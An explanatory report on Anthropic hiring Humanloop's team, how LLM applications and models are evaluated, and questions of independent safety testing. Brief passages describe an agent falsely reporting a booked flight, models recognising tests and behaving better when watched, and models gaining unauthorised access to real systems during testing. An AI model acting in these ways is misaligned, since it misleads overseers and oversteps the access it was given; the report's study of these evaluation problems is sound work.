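# Humanloop's move to Anthropic and what it shows about evaluation tools at frontier AI labs

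## What did Humanloop build, and what did Anthropic take on?

Humanloop was a London software company whose main product let businesses test and monitor applications built on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text. It started in 2020 as a spinout from University College London. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, hired Humanloop's three active co-founders and most of its small staff. Anthropic said it had not bought the company. Humanloop's product shut down on 8 September 2025.

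Humanloop's product was mainly for evaluating applications built on AI models. An evaluation, or "eval", is a repeatable test that gives an AI system fixed tasks and scores what it does. An application evaluation tests a product built on a model, for instance whether a payroll firm's support assistant answers payroll questions correctly. A release evaluation, by contrast, tests a model's own capabilities and risks before a lab deploys it.

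### Why language-model applications are hard to test

Programmers check ordinary software largely with unit tests. A unit test runs a small piece of code on a known input and compares the result with the correct output. It normally gives the same result until somebody changes the code. In *Evaluating LLM Applications*, Peter Hayes drew on his work as Humanloop's co-founder and chief technology officer to explain why this approach works poorly for language models. A language model generates words by probability, so the same prompt (the instructions the model receives) can produce different text on two runs. Many different texts can also be right. Two plain sentences or a numbered list might serve a customer with a payslip problem equally well, so the tester has no single correct text to compare the answer with. The tasks also tend to be open-ended, and every test run costs money and takes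 time.

Developers usually build an application by combining the model with search over the firm's documents, tools that let the model act on other systems, and a memory of earlier conversations. These parts interact in ways that are hard to predict. Hayes recalled a prompt whose performance depended on stray separator characters that nobody had removed when splitting documents into searchable chunks.

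All this makes it easy to damage an application without noticing. A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work. In ordinary software it often produces an error code or a crash, but an LLM application still returns fluent text that is wrong more often, or wrong about one topic. Rewording a prompt can cause this, and so can switching to a newer model that is better on average. In *Humanloop is moving to General Availability*, Humanloop's chief executive, Raza Habib, warned that teams without good tests could introduce regressions by accident or "endlessly tweak prompts without measurable improvement".

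### From labelling data to testing applications

Two professors at University College London, David Barber and Emine Yilmaz, started Humanloop with Habib, Hayes and Jordan Burgess, a machine learning engineer who had worked at Amazon. Most AI systems of the time learned from thousands of examples that people had labelled by hand. Humanloop's software initially picked out the examples that would teach a model most and asked a human expert to label only those. UCLB, the university's commercialisation company and an investor in Humanloop, claimed in its funding announcement, *Humanloop raises funding to teach AI to learn from humans faster* (2020), that the software needed ten times less human training than existing systems.

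Two years later, Humanloop was still working on data labelling. Tech.eu's *Index Ventures backs Humanloop with $2.6 million to help humans teach AI* (2022) describes a seed round in July 2022 and a product called Programmatic, which largely automated the labelling of large data sets.

Language models then removed much of the need for it. In *Announcing*, which opened the company's first LLM product to developers, Habib pointed out that a developer could often get good results from a model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 with a short instruction and a few examples. ZenML, a software vendor that summarised a podcast about the company, dates the change of business to around late 2022 and says the founders expected the labelling market to shrink. The new product recorded a model's outputs and users' feedback on them, including clicks on a thumbs-up button. It could also test several prompts on live users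 to learn which one did best. Habib was already complaining that evaluation was subjective and difficult, and that building a product was hard even when making a demo was easy.

By 2024 that prompt-testing tool had grown into what Habib called an "evals-platform", and Humanloop opened it to all businesses. Trade writers call such software LLMOps, meaning tools for running language-model applications, including prompt versions, monitoring and evaluation. Customers included the payroll company Gusto, the compliance software company Vanta and the language-learning company Duolingo, where linguists refined the prompts. Hayes reported in *A look back at 2024* that the platform processed millions of records a day from thousands of AI products, and that evaluation was probably the area of heaviest investment. In April 2025 the technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2025) still described it as an "emerging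 platform", so it was probably better known among specialists than to the general public.

### How the platform worked

A customer started by storing its prompts on Humanloop. According to Humanloop's *Prompts*, a stored prompt included the wording, the choice of model, settings such as the one that controls randomness, and any tools the model could call. Changing any of these created a new version. Without this record, a team whose results get worse can't easily find out what it changed earlier.

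Each time an application ran, Humanloop's platform kept a log of the inputs, the output and details such as which version produced it (Humanloop, *Logs*). One log is enough for an application that calls the model once, but an assistant that searches a database, reads the result, searches again and then writes an answer needs a trace, which is a record of every step and tool call in one run. Humanloop added traces in September 2024 under the name Flows (Humanloop, *Introducing Flows*, 2024). In an example from Humanloop's *Flows*, a program searches Wikipedia to answer questions, and the trace records each search alongside each call to the model. A developer who gets a wrong answer can then see whether the search found the wrong article or the model misread the right one.

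A test case, which Humanloop's *Datasets* calls a "Datapoint", holds the inputs for one run, any earlier messages in the conversation, and optionally a target, such as the desired answer. Customers could write test cases by hand or pull them from logs of real use. Hayes thought real interactions were the most valuable source because they show what users actually ask.

Something then had to score the outputs. This report calls it a grader, and Humanloop's own word was "Evaluator". Humanloop's *Evaluators* describes three kinds:

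| Grader | What it does | Strengths and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Applies fixed rules, such as a cost limit or a required text pattern | Fast and cheap, but crude |
| Model | Scores the output against written criteria, a method known as LLM-as-judge | Handles tone and relevance for far less than a person costs, but can be biased |
| Human | A user or an in-house expert gives a judgment | Usually the most reliable, and the slowest and most expensive |

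Hayes cited mixed evidence on whether model graders can be trusted. In one study, GPT-4 agreed with human judgments more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. In another, which covered 15 language models, trivial details such as the order of the answers could affect the verdict. GPT-4 is now an old model and the percentage will have changed, but Hayes's advice still applies. He recommended that teams compare the grader with human scores on their own task before relying on it, and spend scarce expert time on improving it.

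Humanloop used the same graders before and after an application's release. In offline evaluation, before release, the platform ran one version of the application on every test case and combined the graders' judgments into an overall score. The graders received each test case along with the output, so they could compare the answer with a target. Online monitoring scored the outputs of an application already in use. Here the graders received only the log, because nobody had written down the right answer to a question a customer had just asked. Monitoring was therefore better at catching drift, rising costs or a rude tone than at catching a confident factual error. Humanloop's *LLM Observability* explains that code and model graders ran on live logs automatically, while human feedback came in separately. Staff could then improve the offline test by turning a troubling log into a new test case.

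In a customer case study, Humanloop described how Gusto used these parts together for its support assistant, Gus. The system tested every proposed change to a prompt or model on a set of real customer queries. It showed the accuracy score beside the engineer's proposed code and blocked the release if the score fell below Gusto's threshold. Support staff, who know payroll questions better than programmers do, reviewed conversations and added test cases. The share of customer enquiries that AI resolved rose from 10% to 30%.

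Humanloop published that last figure to win customers, and there was no comparison group, so better models or more staff effort may account for part of the rise. The case study also describes the tripling as improved "accuracy", although the numbers are for enquiries resolved without a person. An assistant can resolve more enquiries because it answers better or because it attempts more of them.

### An illustrative comparison of two prompts

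A score is only useful if the team can tell a real improvement from luck. For example, a firm might test two prompts for a support assistant. The old prompt passes 164 of 200 test cases (82%), and the new one passes 172 of a separate set of 200 (86%). The firm then has to decide whether that difference justifies switching.

Each set is a sample of all the questions customers might ask, and another sample would have given a slightly different pass rate. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For a pass rate *p* on *n* cases, its square is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and for two separate sets the squares add:

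SE = √(0.82 × 0.18/200 + 0.86 × 0.14/200) ≈ 0.037

That is about 3.7 percentage points, nearly as large as the 4-point gap itself. A rough 95% interval for the true difference runs from 3 points worse to 11 points better. If the two prompts were equally good, more than a quarter of such comparisons would still show a gap at least this big in one direction or the other. The new prompt may well be better, but this test is only weak evidence for it.

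More cases would help, but slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. Quadrupling the cases to 800 for each prompt would halve the standard error to about 1.8 points. A 4-point gap would then be more than twice the standard error, roughly the usual threshold for ruling out chance. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 4-point improvement, the firm would need about 1,300 cases for each prompt, and writing answers to that many payroll questions would take a lot of work.

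Running both prompts on the same 200 cases is usually the easier remedy. With separate sets, one prompt may happen to get more of the questions that are hard for any prompt. A shared set removes that source of luck, so only the cases where the prompts disagree matter. Suppose the new prompt fixes 14 old failures and breaks 6 answers that used to pass. The gain is still 8 cases, or 4 points, but the standard error falls to about 2.2 points. With 10 fixed and 2 broken, it falls to 1.7, and the gap passes the threshold. The firm can also read the broken answers, and may decide that six new mistakes about tax outweigh fourteen better replies about passwords.

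Humanloop's software compared prompts by running every version on the same set of cases, as described in its guide *Run an Evaluation*. Another Humanloop guide shows how to score each version of a support agent for cost, speed and closeness to the expected answer.

Neither remedy fixes a test with a bad grader. If the judge model is biased toward long answers and the new prompt produces them, running 10,000 cases will only make the mistake look more certain. Randomness in the model's output is easier to deal with, since the firm can run each case several times and average the scores.

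### The terms of the move

Humanloop told its customers first, in an email that one user posted on the technology forum Hacker News on 17 July 2025 (BillinghamJ, 2025, *Tell HN*). Humanloop wrote that it had "entered into a process to be acquired", without naming the buyer, and planned to shut the platform on 8 September. Customers had a little over seven weeks to export their data, which Humanloop promised to delete from its servers and backups soon after the closure. In a comment on the post, the founder of Agenta, a competing platform, called Humanloop maybe the first company in LLMOps and credited it with some of the field's standard ways of working.

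Billing stopped on 30 July. On 13 August Anthropic confirmed the hires, and Humanloop (2025) published a closure notice that began "Following our acquisition". The closure date stayed at 8 September, and the *Real ROI* page from AI Engineer, a conference organiser, now lists the platform as no longer available.

The word "acquisition" is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic said. Sifted's *Anthropic hires cofounders of AI startup HumanLoop* (2025) established that Anthropic had acquired neither the company nor its intellectual property. Drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, Bowden (2025), in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*, added that Anthropic had not acquired the assets either, but used the phrase "effectively acquired". Y Combinator, one of Humanloop's investors, lists the company's status as "Acquired" on its page *Humanloop*. A writer at BusinessCloud admitted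 to first misreading the announcement as a purchase of the company.

The July plan may have been for an ordinary purchase whose terms later changed, or the founders may have used the word loosely for a deal that ended their company. The parties have not published the terms, so an outsider can't tell. Anthropic's denial is better evidence about who owns the software, because it addresses that question directly and Humanloop's notice was about refunds and exports.

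Business reporters call a deal like this an acqui-hire because its purpose is to obtain a company's staff. Sifted distinguishes buying a company for its employees from a "reverse acqui-hire", in which the buyer hires the team without buying the company. The Humanloop deal, as Anthropic describes it, is a reverse acqui-hire. Mind the Product's *Anthropic buys Humanloop talent, spending on data centres to reach $3 trillion* notes that this kind of deal spares the buyer much of the legal and financial work of a full acquisition, and some of the scrutiny.

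Humanloop's funding and the number of staff who moved were both small. Bowden gives the company's total funding as $7.91 million, which Habib had rounded to $8 million. Reports differ on how many people moved. Sifted wrote of "around 10 or so" employees, but also of the three founders plus most of a team of a dozen or so engineers and researchers. Mind the Product reported that the founders and a dozen others moved. Y Combinator lists a team of 14 without saying whether that includes the founders. These reports put the number only somewhere between ten and fifteen. None of them names Barber or Yilmaz, the two professors, among the hires.

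Anthropic gave its reason in a short statement to Sifted from Brad Abrams, who led product work on the company's API, the interface developers use to build on Claude. Abrams said the team's "proven experience in AI tooling and evaluation will be invaluable" to Anthropic's work on AI safety and on useful AI systems. He did not say in the statement what the new staff would do or which part of the company they would join.

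Journalists suggested a more commercial motive, which Mousicos (2025) states in the headline *Anthropic Acquires Humanloop, Bids to Strengthen Enterprise Strategy*. City AM's *US giant Anthropic poaches British AI firm founders in OpenAI rivalry* reported the hires alongside a price war in which OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to the American government for a dollar. The enterprise motive is plausible, given Humanloop's customers and the part of Anthropic where Abrams worked, but it is the press's inference. Abrams mentioned neither business customers nor government contracts.

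## What can such a team offer Anthropic's customers?

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, and a business that can't tell whether its application works has good reason to delay releasing it. The problem returns with every new model. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to finish a task. According to the guide, teams without evals face weeks of testing when a more powerful model comes out, while teams with evals can adjust their prompts and upgrade in days. The guide gives no measurements, and Anthropic wants customers to upgrade, but the claim is plausible because a team with a test suite can rerun it on the new model and read the failures instead of trying things by hand or waiting for complaints.

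When a customer upgrades to a newer Claude model, changing the code is now the easier part. Anthropic's *Claude API skill* documents a command that rewrites the customer's software for the new model. The command then leaves a checklist for a person to work through, which typically includes tests of the whole system and a new review of costs.

Weak tests can also hide a model's improvements. Qodo, a startup that sells code review, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests used short coding tasks and the model had improved on longer ones. Qodo then built new tests that showed the gains. This example comes from Anthropic's own guide and is favourable to the company, but it shows why a lab might care how well its customers test models.

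Good tests can also help a customer leave. The same 200 payroll questions that show a new Claude model is better may show that a rival's cheaper model is good enough. Matt Rogers, chief executive of Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Anthropic therefore gains most from customers' tests on hard tasks, where its models have a lead, and may lose business on simple ones such as sorting email.

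### Anthropic's business customers

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business clients, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, and more than 1,000 of them spend over $1 million a year. In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to a count by the payments company Ramp that Axios reported.

Anthropic applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the filing that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That is about fourteen times the $1.16 billion that *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives for the same months of 2025.

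Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives Anthropic's run rate as $9 billion at the end of 2025, rising to $30 billion by April 2026. A run rate scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year, so for a company growing this fast it is well above its revenue over the previous twelve months.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's top five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Helping one of them adopt a new model could be worth more than Humanloop ever raised. But the Humanloop hires can't explain much of the growth, since they were about a dozen people in a company that had 5,300 employees by the end of September 2026.

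When the hires took place, Anthropic was still trying to win large institutions as customers. Its one-dollar offer to the American government could pay off only if agencies later renewed at closer to full price. Officials can defend a renewal more easily if they can show that the product works. The link between the offer and the hires is inferred from their timing.

Anthropic got none of Humanloop's software, so it had to build anything it wanted to offer these customers. A news report, reposted by aggregoctt as *Anthropic nabs Humanloop team as competition for enterprise AI talent heats up*, called the missing software a "moot point" because intellectual property in this industry "lives in the brain". If so, the team's value should show up in what Anthropic has built since.

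### From recipes to a full guide

Anthropic was already helping customers test prompts and models before August 2025. In March 2024, *Building Evals* (Albert, 2024) gave developers a method of offline evaluation for checking whether a new prompt had helped or a model was good enough to launch. From July 2024, Anthropic's developer console could also generate test cases, run a prompt on them and show the outputs of different versions side by side for a person to grade.

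The 2026 guide goes much further, mainly because agents are harder to test than single answers. An agent may tell a customer that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Anthropic therefore advises developers to check the database and to avoid grading the exact steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't expect. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. That is far fewer than the 1,300 cases per prompt needed to detect a 4-point gain reliably, but early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which a small test can detect.

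Much of the advice is about questioning the test's results. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a public set of research tasks. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce. After the researcher fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95%. A business that saw only the first score might have decided the model couldn't do the work.

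### Two measures of reliability

An agent can succeed at a task on Monday and fail at the same task on Tuesday. The guide gives two ways to measure this. If *p* is the chance of success on one try and *k* is the number of tries, then:

- pass@k is the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*
- pass^k is the chance that every try succeeds, *p*^*k*

An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries (1 − 0.25³) and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times (0.75³).

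The right measure depends on the product. A programmer who asks for three versions of a function, and has tests to pick out a working one, cares about the 98% chance that at least one works. A payroll firm whose customers ask the same question three times cares about the 42% chance that all three answers are right, because the other 58% of the time at least one customer gets a wrong answer. To get all three right 95% of the time, the agent would have to succeed on about 98.3% of single tries.

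Both formulas apply to one task at a time and assume that the tries are independent, so using them with an average over many tasks can mislead. Suppose an agent always succeeds on three quarters of its tasks and always fails on the rest. Its average is also 75%, but both measures stay at 75% over three tries because repeating a task never changes the result. Developers have to run each task several times to find out which kind of agent they have.

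### Tests for skills and plugins

Anthropic has also added testing to the tools that customers use to adapt Claude. A skill is a set of written instructions that Claude loads for a particular kind of work, such as reviewing a contract. Anthropic added tests to its skill-creator, which helps people write skills, after noticing that most authors were experts in their subject without an engineering background. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* explains that an author supplies some prompts and describes a good result, without writing code. Claude then runs the tests and records the pass rate, time and amount of text processed. It can also compare two versions of a skill, using a judge that isn't told which version produced each output.

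The tests also cover whether Claude loads the skill at the right moments. Anthropic tried this on six of its public document-creation skills, and five improved. Authors can also use the tests to find out when a skill has become useless. If a newer model passes without the skill, the author can delete it.

In September 2026 Anthropic added the command `claude plugin eval` to Claude Code, its coding agent, according to Shocm's *claude plugin eval* (2026). A plugin is a package of skills and other additions that a team can share. The command gives Claude a realistic request in a fresh session and applies pass-or-fail graders to the result. Anthropic's *Test plugins with evals* explains that each case runs three times with the plugin and three times without it, and that the difference between the two scores is what the plugin contributed. A team can run the command automatically on every proposed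 change and block any that score too low, much as Gusto did with Humanloop.

By default, a case passes only if every grader passes in all three runs. This is the stricter of the two reliability measures, so a plugin that works 75% of the time on a case will pass it only 42% of the time.

Three runs are still very few for judging any single case. Suppose Claude passes a case 75% of the time whether or not it has the plugin. The two sets of three runs will give different scores about 62% of the time, and an author could mistake the difference for an effect of the plugin. An average over the whole suite is safer, but larger suites cost more. At the default settings, 20 cases need 120 agent sessions, plus any calls to a judge model, and the customer pays for all of them.

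### How `build-eval` and `hillclimb` work

The same month, Anthropic released two commands for testing whole applications. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) describes `build-eval`, which creates a test, and `hillclimb`, which improves the application against it. In both, Claude does most of the work and a person approves it. The process has five main steps.

To choose test cases, Claude first asks about sensitive data, then looks for transcripts of real use, followed by bug reports and support tickets. Its next choice is five to ten cases that the developer writes by hand, and its last is cases it invents from the application's code. The developer then sees every input on a simple page and has to confirm the set.

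Martin warns against choosing cases only because the current model fails them. Each model has its own odd weaknesses, so a test built from one model's failures mostly measures that model's weaknesses, and the next model may score much higher without being much more useful. Martin advises picking cases whose difficulty a person can explain. The best model should still score well below 100%, or the test can't measure improvement. But a case that fails on every run is often impossible or badly worded.

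Claude picks the cheapest suitable grader. If the application must choose one of six labels for an email, a few lines of code can check the answer. If many answers would be acceptable, Claude sets up a judge model with a list of claims to check. A judge can check a claim such as "States the correct payment date", but a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 doesn't define what a 3 means. The judge should be a different model from the one under test.

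To check the grader against human judgment, Claude grades a handful of cases and asks the developer whether they would have scored any of them differently. If so, the grader may be wrong, or the developer may not yet have decided what a good answer was.

With `hillclimb`, Claude changes one thing in the application at a time and reruns the test after each change. If it reworded the prompt and switched the model together, a higher score wouldn't show which change had helped, and one change might have hidden harm done by the other.

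Developers hold some test cases out of the improvement process to catch overfitting, which means getting better at the test without getting better at the job. This can happen by luck alone. Suppose ten versions of a prompt are equally good and each has an 80% chance of passing any case. On a 50-case test, the best of the ten will score about 88% on average. A developer who keeps that version will think it gained 8 points, but on fresh cases it will drop back to about 80%. An automated tool increases this risk because it can try many more versions than a person would. Held-out cases also become less reliable with repeated use, since a developer who keeps choosing the version that scores best on them is fitting the application to those cases too.

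### A trial on an apartment-leasing assistant

Hamel Husain, a consultant who teaches evals, tested the new commands within two days of their release. Husain (2026), in *Claude's new auto eval tool*, reports using them with Isaac Flath, on a livestream, to examine conversations from an assistant that helps people lease apartments. They found three faults:

1. Claude proposed several possible problems and asked them to choose one to test before they had read any conversations. They took the recommended option, the rules for transferring a call, without knowing whether transfers were really going wrong.
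2. Claude asked them to check its labels by reading long conversations in a text file and typing corrections into a separate chat. Later it showed them only totals and asked if they would have scored any case differently, which they couldn't know. They eventually had Claude build a web page for the job.
3. The grader combined four different checks on call transfers into one result. Code could handle three of them, and only the fourth needed a judge model.

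The tool was much better at finding problems. It found faults in formatting, voice behaviour and transferring callers to a person, and Husain called this the strongest performance he had seen from a tool that looks for issues in one pass. He still advised readers to "hold off for now". The tool's author later thanked him for the feedback and promised to update the tool.

Husain has some interest in finding fault with Anthropic's version. He sells a course on evals, which the same page advertises, and *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) describes his free alternative. But his complaints are specific, and his screenshots support them. The complaints also fit Anthropic's own advice, since Martin wants developers to review inputs on a readable page and use code wherever code is enough. The trial suggests that the tool didn't reliably follow its designers' principles at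 launch, but it was one session with one application, and Anthropic may since have fixed the faults.

### How the tools compare with Humanloop's

Anthropic's tools cover much of what Humanloop's platform did before a release, and less of what it did afterwards.

| Function | Humanloop's platform | Anthropic's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt versions | Stored every version with its model and settings | Leave this to the customer's own code records |
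| Test cases | Customers wrote them or copied them from logs | Claude collects them, or invents them if necessary |
| Graders | Code, model or human | The same three kinds; Claude writes the first two |
| Comparing versions | Ran each version on the same cases | Blind comparison of skills; runs with and without a plugin |
| Blocking bad releases | Stopped a change that scored below a threshold | `claude plugin eval` can do this for plugins |
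| Traces | Recorded each step, in tests and in live use | Record each step of a test run |
| Online monitoring | Graded live outputs automatically | Not part of these testing tools |
| Expert review | A shared web application | Mostly chat and generated pages |

The biggest gap is monitoring. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, which announces a hosted service for running agents, lists end-to-end tracing among the requirements for a live agent. But Anthropic refers customers to outside products such as Braintrust, LangSmith, Langfuse and Arize for grading live outputs. It was recommending these products five months after hiring the Humanloop team, which had just shut down a similar platform.

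Humanloop customers could compare models from different developers in one place. But according to Anthropic, the skill that contains `build-eval` doesn't activate for code that uses another company's software development kit, such as OpenAI's. The skill is therefore more useful for improving a Claude application than for deciding whether to use Claude.

Anthropic's tools save work that Humanloop's customers had to do themselves. Gusto's staff wrote test cases and reviewed conversations, while `build-eval` drafts the cases and graders within the customer's own code. Husain's experience suggests that people still need to do the reviewing, and that a good interface for it matters. Humanloop had spent years working on that interface.

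### What the former staff have worked on

No public source credits a former Humanloop employee with any of these tools. AI Engineer's *Raza Habib* lists Habib as working at Anthropic and describes his ideas about testing, but doesn't name any product he has worked on there. The January guide lists four authors and thanks fourteen other people by name, and none of them is a Humanloop founder. Martin wrote the article introducing `build-eval` and `hillclimb`, and Husain didn't name the tool's author.

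This is weak evidence that the team was uninvolved. The guide's thanks end with "and others", and software companies often don't say who built a feature. The press named only the three founders among the hires, so outsiders might not recognize other Humanloop engineers in a list of credits.

The resemblance between the products also doesn't show whether former Humanloop staff helped build Anthropic's tools. Habib wanted subject experts to shape and judge AI products directly, and skill-creator now lets them write tests without code. But Husain also puts people who read the data at the centre of testing, and Anthropic was teaching offline evaluation more than a year before the hires. The former Humanloop staff may instead have worked on something Anthropic hasn't announced.

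## Can the same skills help Anthropic test its own models?

Many of the same skills apply, because Anthropic tests Claude with much the same methods that Humanloop's customers used on their applications. But testing a model before release also takes knowledge that a company testing payroll software doesn't need, such as how someone might use a model to make a weapon, or how a model behaves when it recognises that it is being tested.

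### How release evaluation differs from application evaluation

Suppose a pharmacy builds an assistant on Claude, and a customer asks it for the right dose of a painkiller. The pharmacy needs to know whether the answer matches its own guidance, while Anthropic has to think about everyone who might ask Claude that question, in any product. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives drug dosing as an example of a request made without harmful intent but with a high risk of accidental harm. Its other example is a user who asks for instructions on self-harm.

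Anthropic defines a safety eval as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, taking into account the harm's likelihood and severity. The company uses the scores to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training should address. A fault in Claude can affect every product that runs on it, not just a single assistant such as a pharmacy's.

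Release evaluation also covers capabilities, which Anthropic's definition of a safety eval leaves out. Testers need to know whether a model can break into a computer network as well as whether it refuses to, because an attacker may find a way around the refusal. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes a team that looks for the full extent of what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and national security. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a separate team that tests whether models stay honest and harmless in a wide range of circumstances.

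Application evaluation and release evaluation both need representative cases, graders that people have checked, repeated runs and readable traces. The statistics differ because a payroll firm usually wants a better average, while a lab often needs to rule out rare failures. If a model gives no harmful replies in a set of independent test conversations, the upper limit on its true rate of harmful replies, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations. After 1,000 such conversations, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean up to 3,000 harmful replies in a million similar conversations. To bring the limit down to 1 in 100,000, the lab would need about 300,000 conversations without a harmful reply.

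Even then, the model may have recognised the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that it may be more common than the company believes. Suppose a model would give harmful replies in 2% of real conversations, but recognises nine tests in ten and gives no harmful replies in those. The testers will measure a rate of about 0.2%. Running more test conversations would make that estimate more precise, but no closer to 2%. Humanloop's customers could mostly ignore this problem, because a payroll assistant is unlikely to calculate tax differently in a test.

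### Designing, running and reporting a safety test

Anthropic divides its November 2026 recommendations into design, running and reporting, and warns that a safety claim about a model is only as sound as the eval behind it. Its other publications show some of what each stage involves.

For national security risks, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes a process in which specialists first define threat models, which are accounts of who might do harm and how. The specialists then probe the AI model at length and help turn their findings into repeatable tests. Some of them need security clearances, which can limit what they may tell the developer. Humanloop's software let experts such as Duolingo's linguists shape a product without writing code. A similar interface would suit biologists too, but designing the tests would still require expertise in biology.

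Good tests also take a long time to make. Eight people spent six months, or about two years of combined work, on BBQ, a test of social bias. One of Anthropic's best engineers then needed a week to get it running.

Some of Anthropic's models at first appeared unbiased on BBQ, scoring 0 on a scale from −1 to 1. A colleague who had helped create BBQ asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and they weren't. Anyone who had read the outputs could have caught this. Anthropic also found that trivial formatting changes, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), could move accuracy on a popular knowledge test by about 5%. These 2023 models are out of date, but testers can still make both mistakes.

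Anthropic's advice on graders overlaps most with Humanloop's work. In guidance linked to its wellbeing research grants, Anthropic tells researchers to check a grader against human experts' labels, consider scoring with a different model from the ones being tested, and read a sample of transcripts themselves. Hayes and Martin gave similar advice for applications. Anthropic also calls for clinical experts, particularly for borderline cases, and warns that simulated users may not behave like real ones.

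Release testers also have to secure the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Claude models running without cyber safeguards have gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests.

When testers report a result, they have to limit their claims to what they measured. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading a safety evaluation as a scientist reads an experiment, by asking what the testers measured and which claims that supports. For example, a low rate of harmful replies to typed questions is little evidence of how an agent that can move money will behave. Anthropic's wellbeing guidance adds that researchers should publish how well their grader agreed with the experts.

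Published test results can also be wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected its results for one coding test in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which describes the models' pre-release tests (Anthropic, 2025). A platform like Humanloop's makes such errors easier to trace because it records the version and run that produced each score.

| Step | Close to Humanloop's work | Needs other expertise |
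|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | Collecting realistic inputs and storing them | Knowing how someone could cause serious harm |
| Grading | Checking a judge model against human scores | Deciding what counts as dangerous in medicine or weapons research |
| Running | Repeated runs, traces and comparisons of versions | Drawing out a model's full abilities, and containing it |
| Interpreting | Telling a real change from luck | Allowing for models that recognise tests |
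| Reporting | Keeping each score with its run | Judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

### Did Anthropic hire the team for safety work?

Nothing in Abrams's statement or the press reports of the move indicates that any former Humanloop staff were assigned to release evaluation. The case for a safety purpose rests on the overlap in methods and Abrams's remark that their experience would help with AI safety.

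That overlap extends beyond testing to monitoring. An appendix of Anthropic's Risk Report covers how the company monitors internal use of its models, including automated checks after the event and evaluations of those checks. Humanloop's platform also scored live outputs automatically, but its customers were mostly looking for bad answers or rising costs, while Anthropic is looking for a model that acts against its developer's wishes.

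However, Abrams led product work on the API, and Humanloop served application developers. A lab that mainly wanted help with dangerous capabilities would be more likely to recruit specialists in cyberattacks, biology or deceptive models. Safety is also central to Anthropic's public image, so an executive might mention it when announcing almost any hire.

Work on products can still prevent harm. A pharmacy that tests its assistant well may catch dangerous doses that Anthropic's general tests miss. But helping the pharmacy is a different job from helping to decide whether to release a model. The team more likely went to work on products, and a role in release evaluation is only a possibility.

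### Why better tools don't make the results independent

Even with better software, a lab that tests its own model still chooses the tests, decides how hard to look for problems and picks what to publish. It also still stands to lose money if the results are bad.

A disagreement over Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows how much the choice of what to publish can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

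METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who had only the public version couldn't have seen how close the judgment was.

Good internal tools can make an outside evaluator's job easier. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, needed so much scientific and engineering help to test Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities that Anthropic had to divert resources from its own evaluations. Clear traces and repeatable runs would reduce the need for such help. They would also let outsiders check the lab's work, if the lab gave them access to the records.

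### What Accenture and METR may see and publish

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate its models from inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the partnership. Its tasks include attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards.

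Embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's, so they can watch a model during training, follow decisions about its release and question staff. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information it defined in advance, and it decides which facts belong in them.

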